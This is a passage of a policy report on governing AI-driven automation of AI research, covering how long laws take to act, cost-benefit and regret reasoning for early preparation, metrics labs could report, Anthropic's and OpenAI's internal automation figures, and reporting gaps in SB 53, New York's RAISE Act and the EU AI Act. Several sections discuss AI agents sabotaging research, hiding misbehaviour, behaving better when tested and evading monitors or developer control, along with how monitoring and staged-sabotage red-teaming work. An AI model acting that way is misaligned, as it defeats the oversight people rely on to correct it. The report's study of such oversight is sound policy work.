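The last column of the table compares each law with Chan and colleagues' example, as if full automation had arrived on the day the law was signed. In that example, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation, and the pace after t months is 19/(19 − t) times the starting pace.

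| Law | Proposed | Signed | In force, or first enforceable | Wait after signature | Modelled pace by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.2 times the starting pace |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 2.7 times |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | almost 26 months | past the 19 months the equation can describe |

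In California and Europe, most of the delay comes before a law is signed. SB 53 became enforceable a year after it was proposed, the RAISE Act will have taken 22 months, and the European rules took more than five years. The European duties began a year before the European Commission could enforce them. Audits probably need the longest preparation, because auditors need training and agreed standards before they can start. Bommasani and colleagues noted that by June 2025 Illinois was considering annual outside audits.

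Confirmation also takes time. If it took 13 months, as it did at Anthropic, and legislators then wrote and passed a law in a day that took effect three months after signing, as SB 53 did, the whole process would take 16 months. In the model, progress would be more than six times as fast by then. But an acceleration that steep should be easier to detect than Anthropic's, so the real delay might be shorter.

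The comparison is also unfair to legislators in some ways. Full automation hasn't happened, and the 17-month figure depends on a very uncertain estimate. Governments can amend existing laws faster than they can write new ones, and they can move quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within three weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

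But that money reached people quickly because the tax authority already had many of their addresses and bank details. AI regulators have much less to build on. A government could write the details of a rule during a crisis, but it would struggle to recruit experts, develop measurement tools and win companies' trust at the same time.

Some preparations may also be impossible later. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of an agreement to share power after advanced AI arrives. Parties have a reason to sign one while they don't know who will be ahead, but a party that is already far ahead has much less reason to. The paper also includes a thought experiment in which the last century happens ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

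### When is preparation worth the cost?

None of this shows that a particular measure is a good idea. For that, a government has to compare the cost with the harm that the measure might prevent. Let

- c be the cost of preparing now,
- p be the chance of an acceleration,
- L be the loss if it comes and preparation starts late, and
- Δ (delta) be the share of that loss that early preparation would avert.

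If the government waits, its expected loss is p·L. If it prepares now, it pays c and faces a smaller expected loss, p·(1 − Δ)·L. Preparing now is cheaper on average if c + p·(1 − Δ)·L < p·L, which simplifies to

c < p·Δ·L

The figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Case | c | p | Δ | L | p·Δ·L | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $2 billion | 10% | 5% | $1 trillion | $5 billion | Prepare |
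| Acceleration less likely | $2 billion | 5% | 5% | $1 trillion | $2.5 billion | Prepare |
| Early start helps little | $2 billion | 10% | 1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | Wait |
| Expensive measure | $20 billion | 10% | 5% | $1 trillion | $5 billion | Wait |

In the starting example, spending $2 billion on preparation is worthwhile if the chance of an acceleration is above 4%. The median expert in METR's 2025 forecasting study gave 20% for a related event, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. At either probability, the $2 billion measure would be worthwhile but the $20 billion one, which needs a chance above 40%, would not. People can therefore disagree substantially about the odds and still agree about what to do.

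The rule ignores the cost of preparing late, so it makes early preparation look slightly worse than it is. But c has to include public spending and also any harm a measure does by delaying useful technology or creating powers that a government could abuse.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing and standards body. Ten years at $84 million would cost $840 million. Under the rule, with the same p and L as in the starting example, the money would be well spent if it averted 0.84% of the loss. CAISI would also do useful work if no acceleration came, so the true cost of preparation is lower than $840 million.

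Δ, the damage from a late start, is much harder to estimate. It may be small if advanced AI can help governments catch up, for example by drafting rules and monitoring other AI systems. Forethought accepts that some problems can wait for such help, but argues that others will arrive before people have AI systems they can trust to handle them.

Early preparation could also fail if legislatures won't adopt the measures it produces. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to judge 11 categories of measures over three rounds. The experts were not optimistic that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical as the study went on. The incidents and measurements of 2026 may have changed some of their minds since.

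In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), Ball called the uncertainty itself the most important fact for policymakers and described how much the public relies on faith in the companies. Yet he opposed mandatory safety and security standards at that time because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones. This is Collingridge's dust problem again, and it is a good reason to think that Δ is low for detailed technical rules. It is a weaker objection to hiring people who could write better rules later.

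Preparation might also protect against bad policy. Fist, Khan and colleagues worry in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a political backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. They aren't sure that slowing down automated research would ever do more good than harm, but they still want the government to prepare for it, because their preferred method would be impossible without preparation.

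### What is a warning worth?

In the table above, the $20 billion measure isn't worth adopting in advance. It would be worth adopting if the government knew an acceleration was coming, because it would then avert 5% of $1 trillion, or $50 billion. Economists use the term "value of information" for the most a decision-maker should pay to learn such things.

Suppose the government could use a reporting system to learn for certain, and early enough to act, whether an acceleration was coming. It would adopt the $20 billion measure only in the 10% of cases where it was needed, and would gain $30 billion in each. Averaged over all cases, the gain would be $3 billion, so the reporting system would be worth at most that much.

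Real indicators are less reliable. If this one caught only half of all accelerations, it would be worth $1.5 billion. If it also gave a false alarm in a tenth of the cases where no acceleration was coming, the government would waste $20 billion in 9% of all cases, an average loss of $1.8 billion. Because that loss exceeds the $1.5 billion gain, the government would do better to ignore the indicator, which would then be worth nothing for this decision.

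Information is valuable only if it is accurate enough to change a decision and arrives while the decision still matters. METR's study does fairly well by this standard, because it detected the change at Anthropic when the pace had only doubled. But its range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to justify an expensive response by itself. Repeated measurements at several companies would narrow it. This is largely why Chan and colleagues made visibility into the companies their first priority.

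Even a perfect warning would be worthless if the government had no legal power to adopt the $20 billion measure, or nobody to carry it out. Reporting rules and the capacity to act on the reports therefore make each other more valuable.

### Choosing without agreed odds

All of these calculations need a value for p, and the experts don't agree on one. Sarma and colleagues at RAND instead look for policy options that perform well across a range of plausible trajectories for AI development. They aim to avoid options that would be a terrible mistake in any of these trajectories, and they don't have to decide which one is most likely.

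One simple way to do this uses "regret", the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The losses in this table are invented and don't come from RAND.

| Option | Loss if progress stays steady | Loss if it speeds up somewhat | Loss if it explodes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 50 |
| Prepare | 2 | 15 | 60 | 10 |
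| Restrict research now | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

Waiting is best if progress stays steady, and immediate restriction is best if it explodes, but each loses 50 more than the best option if the other case comes true. Preparation never loses more than 10 above the best option. This advantage depends on how well preparation works. If preparing reduced the loss from an explosion only from 100 to 95, it could lose 45 more than the best option, which is hardly better than the alternatives.

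The method still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the trajectories. Waiting looks much better if the analyst leaves out an explosion, and restriction probably looks best if the analyst adds a trajectory that ends in extinction. But disagreements about which trajectories to include are at least easy to see and argue about.

In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to national strategy. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many long-term options as possible. They advise it against organising its policy around winning the race to advanced AI and against restricting the pace. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan similarly call for "low-regret" actions that would make a later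 slowdown possible without committing anyone to it.

### Precaution and its critics

Arguments for early action often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until someone proves it safe.

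The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are useless as guides because every option, including regulation, carries risks. A regulator that keeps a drug off the market until it is certain to be safe also harms the patients whom the drug would have helped. A strong precautionary principle would likewise forbid both unrestricted automated research, which might lead to a loss of control, and restrictions on it, which might delay medical treatments or give the lead to a less careful rival.

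Sunstein's criticism applies to anyone who thinks the mere possibility of disaster is enough to justify action. It is weaker against the rule c < p·Δ·L, as long as c includes the harm that a measure might do. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, one that takes cost into account, so his position gives little support to doing nothing at all.

The rule can justify almost anything if L is big enough. Suppose someone puts the loss from human extinction at $10 quadrillion. A measure with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it would then be worth $10 billion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. The mugger is almost certainly lying, but he can offset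 Pascal's doubt by promising more.

The forecasts show that the chance of an acceleration isn't tiny, but the chance that it leads to extinction, and that a given measure would prevent this, could still be extremely small. A sensible check is to leave extinction out and see if the measure still passes. The $2 billion measure does, since its L of $1 trillion is far less than Covid-19 cost the world. A measure that passes only with extinction included might still be right, but it depends on a number that nobody knows how to estimate.

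The remaining dispute is over how much evidence a government should demand. Supporters of evidence-based policy worry that rules based on speculation will target the wrong harms, burden useful work and be hard to repeal. "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, counters that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect harms that are new or hard to measure, and that companies control much of the evidence. The paper compares calls for more proof with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation, and argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce better evidence.

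The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Bommasani and colleagues favour evidence-based policy, but they count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm, and they recommend policies that generate evidence. A government that accepted only observed harm could never act in time to prevent a one-time disaster. But if it accepted any plausible model, it might restrict research because of the 17-month example, even though the data behind that example are also consistent with a slowdown.

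It makes more sense to demand stronger evidence for more expensive measures. In the illustrative figures above, the $2 billion measure needed a 4% chance of acceleration and the $20 billion one needed 40%. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei now wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. That wait would cost a frontier developer far more than filing a report, so it needs stronger evidence than a reporting requirement does.

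## What should companies measure and report?

Outsiders want to know whether AI systems are taking over AI research, whether this is speeding up progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. No single number measures all three. A company could automate most of its experiments without making faster progress if it has too little computing power. It could also lose track of what its agents are doing while progress continues at the usual pace.

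*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. For oversight, it compares how much checking the research needs with how much it gets. The gap can grow even if people review as much work as before, because AI systems may produce more work, make more mistakes or take part in bigger decisions.

| Metric | What the company counts | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
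| Research benchmarks | Scores on tasks such as coding or replicating a paper | Real research is messier, and models may have seen the answers in training |
| Human–AI comparisons | Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | Results depend on which people and tasks the company picks |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | It doesn't show whether AI systems would attempt sabotage unprompted |
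| Misalignment tests | How often models cheat, deceive or sabotage in tests | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| Compute efficiency | Fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Better data or bigger training runs can cause the same gain |
| Staff surveys | Speed-up that researchers report | People misjudge their own productivity |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run | Staff may play down AI's role |
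| Researchers' time | Hours per activity, logged by software | Software misses thinking done away from the screen |
| Defect reviews | Share of AI-produced work with faults, and when people found them | Faults that nobody finds don't count |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | A low count may mean that the systems evade detection |
| Headcount and performance | Number of researchers and the spread of their output | Hiring also follows funding and strategy |
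| Division of compute | Shares for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Customer demand changes the shares too |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Chip prices change it too |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking |

Most of these metrics lag behind events. They could also change very little at the most important moment. If AI already did 95% of the work, automating the last 5% would barely change the metric, but it could greatly speed up progress if those tasks had been the bottleneck.

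Toner and colleagues identified three indicators that looked both especially valuable and especially easy to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, direct measurements of research progress, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. The size and difficulty of the tasks that companies delegate to AI looked valuable but harder to collect.

Toner and colleagues also rank research skills from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two, so there may be little direct evidence of full automation until shortly before it happens. As a partial remedy, they suggest tracking how quickly AI advances from one level to the next.

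Toner and colleagues gave neither mark to the division of research spending. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues think the capital share of that spending is easy to calculate from existing accounts, and they list it among the figures that companies could report confidentially to governments.

### Code, compute and unreleased models

Companies often quote the share of their code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) puts it at 75% or more of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

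This figure is good evidence that engineers work differently now, but weak evidence of how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day, and AI then adds 400 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. AI's share is 80%, but the team still writes 100 lines a day. The actual figure also can't rise much further, so it would hardly change if AI went from writing the code to deciding what code to write.

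Data on how a company divides its compute is harder to obtain but more informative. AI agents need compute to run, so a company that automates its research will probably devote a growing share of its compute to internal agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest comparing the compute these agents use with the compute used to serve customers, since both grow when the company does.

The capital share is compute spending on research divided by all research spending. It can change even if AI is doing the same research. If a company spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff and other research costs, its capital share is 75%. If the price of compute then halves and the company buys the same amount, the share falls to 60%. If the company instead spends another $2 billion on compute for training runs, the share rises to 83%.

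Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures would replace Whitfill and Wu's guess about research compute and improve estimates of the returns to research effort.

The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one shows how much progress outsiders can't see. Companies can measure this gap in months or in benchmark scores, and Toner and colleagues considered the data easy to collect. The gap matters because METR's evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic came largely from unreleased models.

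The reason for the gap also matters. A company might delay releasing a model to get ahead in research or to fix a safety problem. Treating every large gap as suspicious would encourage companies to release models before they were ready. Companies should therefore report both how long they have had an unreleased model and what they use it for.

### Is anyone still checking the work?

The rate of human review is the share of AI-produced work that a person examines. Suppose agents produce 1,000 code changes a week and people review 500 of them. If the agents' output grows to 5,000 and people still review 500, the rate falls from 50% to 10%. The company could keep the rate at 50% by having reviewers spend a fifth as long on each change, but the rate would not show that reviews had become shorter.

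There are signs that reviewers are under this kind of strain. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code but getting fewer human review comments per line. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and results from open-source projects may not hold at frontier companies. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

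A company can learn more by rechecking a random sample of finished work. If changes that people reviewed contain serious faults as often as changes that nobody reviewed, the review probably isn't achieving much. This comparison can mislead, though, because people tend to review the riskiest changes and some faults are never found.

Automated monitoring can cover far more work, but the monitor may not work well. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

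A separate system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. Through this process, people saw roughly one transcript in every one or two million.

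Those numbers could mean that the agents almost always behave well, or that the monitors miss most of what goes wrong. Oversight red-teaming could help tell these apart. The company would instruct an agent to sabotage experiments and would record how often the monitors caught it. A block rate of one in 47,000 is reassuring if the monitors catch 99% of staged attempts, but much less so if they catch 20%.

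None of these measures shows whether people understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor test this directly by choosing a piece of research and asking the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the division of compute. Its measure of AI's share of research, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

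At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic used its own models to rate internal work records, including Slack messages. By these ratings, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

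The index improves on counting code because it covers other research tasks and accounts for how much direction people gave. An increase this large probably reflects a real change, but the exact figure is less reliable.

AI's share of research work depends heavily on what counts as a piece of work. Suppose that in February a company has 1,000 research jobs, of which AI leads five. By August people are still doing the other 995 as before, but AI now leads 350 jobs, most of them small ones that nobody would have bothered with otherwise. AI's share has risen from 0.5% to 26%, although people have handed over almost nothing. An index that weighted jobs by importance would avoid this problem, but someone would have to judge each job's importance.

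Another weakness is that Claude rates the records. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A model might give too much credit to an agent that writes confident summaries of its work. Anthropic could test for this by having people and another company's model rate a sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. It would also need to use the same model to rate February's and August's records, since a difference between raters could be mistaken for a change in the work.

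The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose that 26% of the work means 26% of researchers' time. If Claude did that part instantly and nothing else changed, the research would take 74% as long and go about 1.35 times as fast, which is less than the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. METR dates that doubling to October 2025, four months before the February reading of under 1%, so research led by Claude, as the index defines it, didn't cause the early part of the acceleration.

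The index also doesn't show that oversight is working. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work at AL4 without understanding it. AL4 therefore includes both careful delegation and rubber-stamping.

Anthropic's compute figures have similar limits. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. A single large experiment could change the shares for a single week. Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

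### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI announced in its September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

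"Can carry out" doesn't specify how often the system succeeds. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, people still had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern who sometimes finishes a three-day project and often needs help with a one-day project is useful, but the label makes the system sound more dependable.

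Much of the September post was about how heavily researchers used agents. By mid-August, researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agent use had grown in all six phases of research since January, but agents rarely did high-level planning.

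These measure effort, not results. An agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours making a discovery. OpenAI also reported that researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but they had more compute as well as better agents, so the increase doesn't show how much the agents contributed. OpenAI itself warned that more lines of code need not mean faster research, according to Free Press Journal.

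In a follow-up post in the autumn, OpenAI estimated that between March and October agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

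That spread makes the averages hard to interpret. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of those two kinds of task, the average success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, it would be about 66%, even if the agents had not improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would make the average understate the agents' improvement. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes that OpenAI warned about such changes in the mix of tasks. OpenAI could correct for them by giving each new model the same fixed set of past tasks.

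OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The question is clever because it expresses the value of AI in terms of other things research needs. But nobody had to make the trade, and people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own speed.

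The most interesting comparison is between effort and results. The Russian report says that agents' daily work per researcher rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays. It also says that OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the whole industry. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and the difference may mean nothing because the two rates cover different models and periods.

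This is a good reason not to treat a surge in agent use as evidence of an intelligence explosion. Staff who worked on OpenAI's recent GPT-6 models also credited people with most of the main ideas, although one pre-training specialist said an agent had suggested important ones. The agents may still be useful for research, since their work may not have reached finished models yet, and progress might have slowed without them.

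Bodkin and colleagues criticize both companies for not saying what value of any metric would lead them to limit their research. Without such a threshold, the 26% figure could rise to 60% and then 90%, and the company would only have to report the increase.

### Who should see the numbers?

Three proposals would give different people access to this information. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants companies and industry bodies to voluntarily publish information about trends in automated research. It would keep legal mandates for risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and the documents that specify how models should behave.

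Chan and colleagues think policymakers should consider requiring companies to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. These would cover possible bottlenecks, the extent of automation, the pace of progress, and how companies decide to expand internal use of a new model.

The third proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), borrows from the rules for publicly traded companies, which must file quarterly reports and disclose major events quickly.

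| | Voluntary publication (IFP) | Mandatory standard reports (Chan and colleagues) | Confidential filings (ARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports indicators | Companies that choose to | Probably companies at the frontier of automated research or above a set threshold | Developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations on one model and spend at least $100 million a year on training |
| Who sees them | Everyone | Governments and outside auditors | The federal government; the public gets summaries on safety and oversight, and a yearly industry report |
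| When | When companies choose | Left open | Every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a major change |

Companies can game all three. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investors, and so have a reason to exaggerate what their AI can do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues worry that companies may understate automation for fear that the government will intervene. So public figures may be too high and confidential ones too low. A company that publishes voluntarily can also stop reporting a figure when it becomes embarrassing.

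ARI tries to limit gaming by relying on quantities that an examiner can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI replaced, would only supplement these. But a company could still have someone click "approve" now and then and relabel autonomous work as supervised. ARI would therefore test whether oversight is meaningful, partly by checking whether the supervisor has enough time and information to assess what the AI did. This is the right thing to check, but it is much harder to audit than a compute log.

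The four-day deadline could also be weaker than it looks, because it starts when a company discovers a major change. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether it had crossed its own threshold, and a company that is slow to reach an unwelcome conclusion can report late without breaking the rule. A numerical trigger, such as a ten-percentage-point rise in the autonomous share of compute, would leave less room for delay.

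The strongest reason against full publication is the need to protect trade secrets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate the sensitivity of staff surveys as low, the capital share as moderate, and the division of compute as high, because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. So companies are least likely to volunteer some of the figures that researchers most need. They could publish percentages without totals, as Anthropic did for safety compute, but rivals can learn even from percentages which methods are worth copying.

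Confidential filings reduce this risk but don't remove it. ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and require security to match the sensitivity of the filings. Still, one agency would hold the research secrets of every leading American developer, making it an obvious target for spies.

Industry averages also leak information when only a few companies report. Suppose three companies report and the average autonomous share of compute is 40%. A company whose share is 30% can work out that the other two average 45%. If only two companies reported, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.

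Voluntary publication also fits poorly with one of IFP's own criteria, that policies shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A company that publishes helps its rivals, which can learn from it without publishing anything themselves. Requiring every company to publish would remove that disadvantage. This may be partly why OpenAI, which already publishes its own figures, says that AI companies should be required to report such indicators publicly.

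The best argument against a mandate comes from people who have worked in government. Some of them told the Georgetown workshop that AI companies were willing to share information informally. If the law required disclosure, company lawyers might take control of what engineers could say, and the required metrics might soon be out of date. ARI would keep the metrics current by putting only broad categories in the statute and letting the regulator update the details. The problem with lawyers is harder to solve, although informal sharing is a weak safeguard if a company can stop whenever it likes.

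Companies could publish some indicators and report others confidentially. Toner and colleagues suggest detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. Companies could publish staff surveys, review rates and the results of oversight tests at little commercial cost, and keep the division of compute for confidential reports. Published figures can be misdescribed. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described Anthropic's 6% and 12% as compute for safety monitoring, when the figures covered safety work in general. But if every report were secret, the public couldn't tell whether a government had received a warning and ignored it.

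## What do current laws and bills require?

No law in California, New York or the European Union specifically requires a company to report how much of its AI research is done by AI systems. IFP finds that US federal and state law requires very little public disclosure of the figures that would show this. The existing laws apply to automated research indirectly, by requiring developers to manage catastrophic risks from models, including some models that they use only internally.

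### The laws already passed

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says it adopts key elements of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

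A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also publish a risk report with each new model it releases. Normally every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

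"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

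The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same definitions as California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a late amendment brought the act closer to California's law but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

California's 15-day deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident. New York's 72 hours start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so the company gains no time by putting off the conclusion. In California, a developer can change the quarterly schedule for its summaries to another "reasonable" one by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

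New York's regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with it and pay its costs. The office may consider new reporting requirements, so New York could probably demand figures on automated research without passing another law. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power.

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which sets out how to assess and report these risks.

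| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models at least partly in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What they publish | Safety framework; risk report with each release | The same | Summary of training content |
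| What they send to regulators | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every quarter | The same | Safety framework; detailed report when a model reaches the market |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, in the framework and the summaries | Yes, in the framework and the summaries | Probably, if the use is in the EU |
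| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue. The state laws may still have some force, because both let the attorney general fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, which can make promises the company once made voluntarily legally binding.

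The revenue threshold is a poor fit for automated research. A company could raise $10 billion from investors, spend it on research agents and sell nothing. Neither state would then require a framework or a quarterly summary from it, however capable its agents became. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

### How internal systems escape the rules

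In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine how these laws treat models that companies use only internally. They find that the laws' scope is unclear, assessments go out of date, and regulators can't see what is happening inside companies.

Both state laws require a risk report only for models that a company "deploys", which they define as making a model available to a third party. A company that keeps a model to itself therefore never has to publish a report on it. The company's framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". Suppose a company gives a new model to 20 researchers in March and 200 in April, and by June the model runs most of the company's experiments. The company could say that extensive use began in any of those months.

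New York's law is further limited to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A popular chatbot will have users there, but a company could run an internal model entirely from offices and data centres elsewhere.

European law is somewhat clearer. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper argue that this usually covers the model inside such a system too. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for this exemption. These boundaries are untested, and a company that ran its research agents only in the United States could argue that the Act doesn't apply to them.

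Assessments go out of date because internal models can change continuously. Suppose a company updates its research model every week and each update improves performance by 2%. After 12 weeks the model is about 27% better. If the company's framework requires a new disclosure only when a single update brings a 10% improvement, none of these updates will trigger one. The European Code requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially or a model gets new tools, but the developer judges which changes are material.

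Regulators learn little even from an up-to-date assessment. California and New York receive summaries rather than test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. New York's register will list the developers but not their internal models. In Europe, companies must submit the detailed report only when a model reaches the market, so if a model stays internal, regulators mainly see the company's general framework. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

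Employees could fill some of this gap. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary research engineer who saw agents tampering with experiments would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

Kwon and Casper based their analysis on the texts of the laws, which regulators may still interpret broadly. The same model can be a research tool and the subject of an experiment on the same day, so a broad rule to close the gaps would burden ordinary testing, but exempting research broadly would excuse most of the activity that matters.

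### What would a report on internal use contain?

SB 53 requires summaries of risk from internal model use but doesn't specify their contents. A company might be able to comply by writing a page stating that it considers the risk low. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a fuller report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the European Code.

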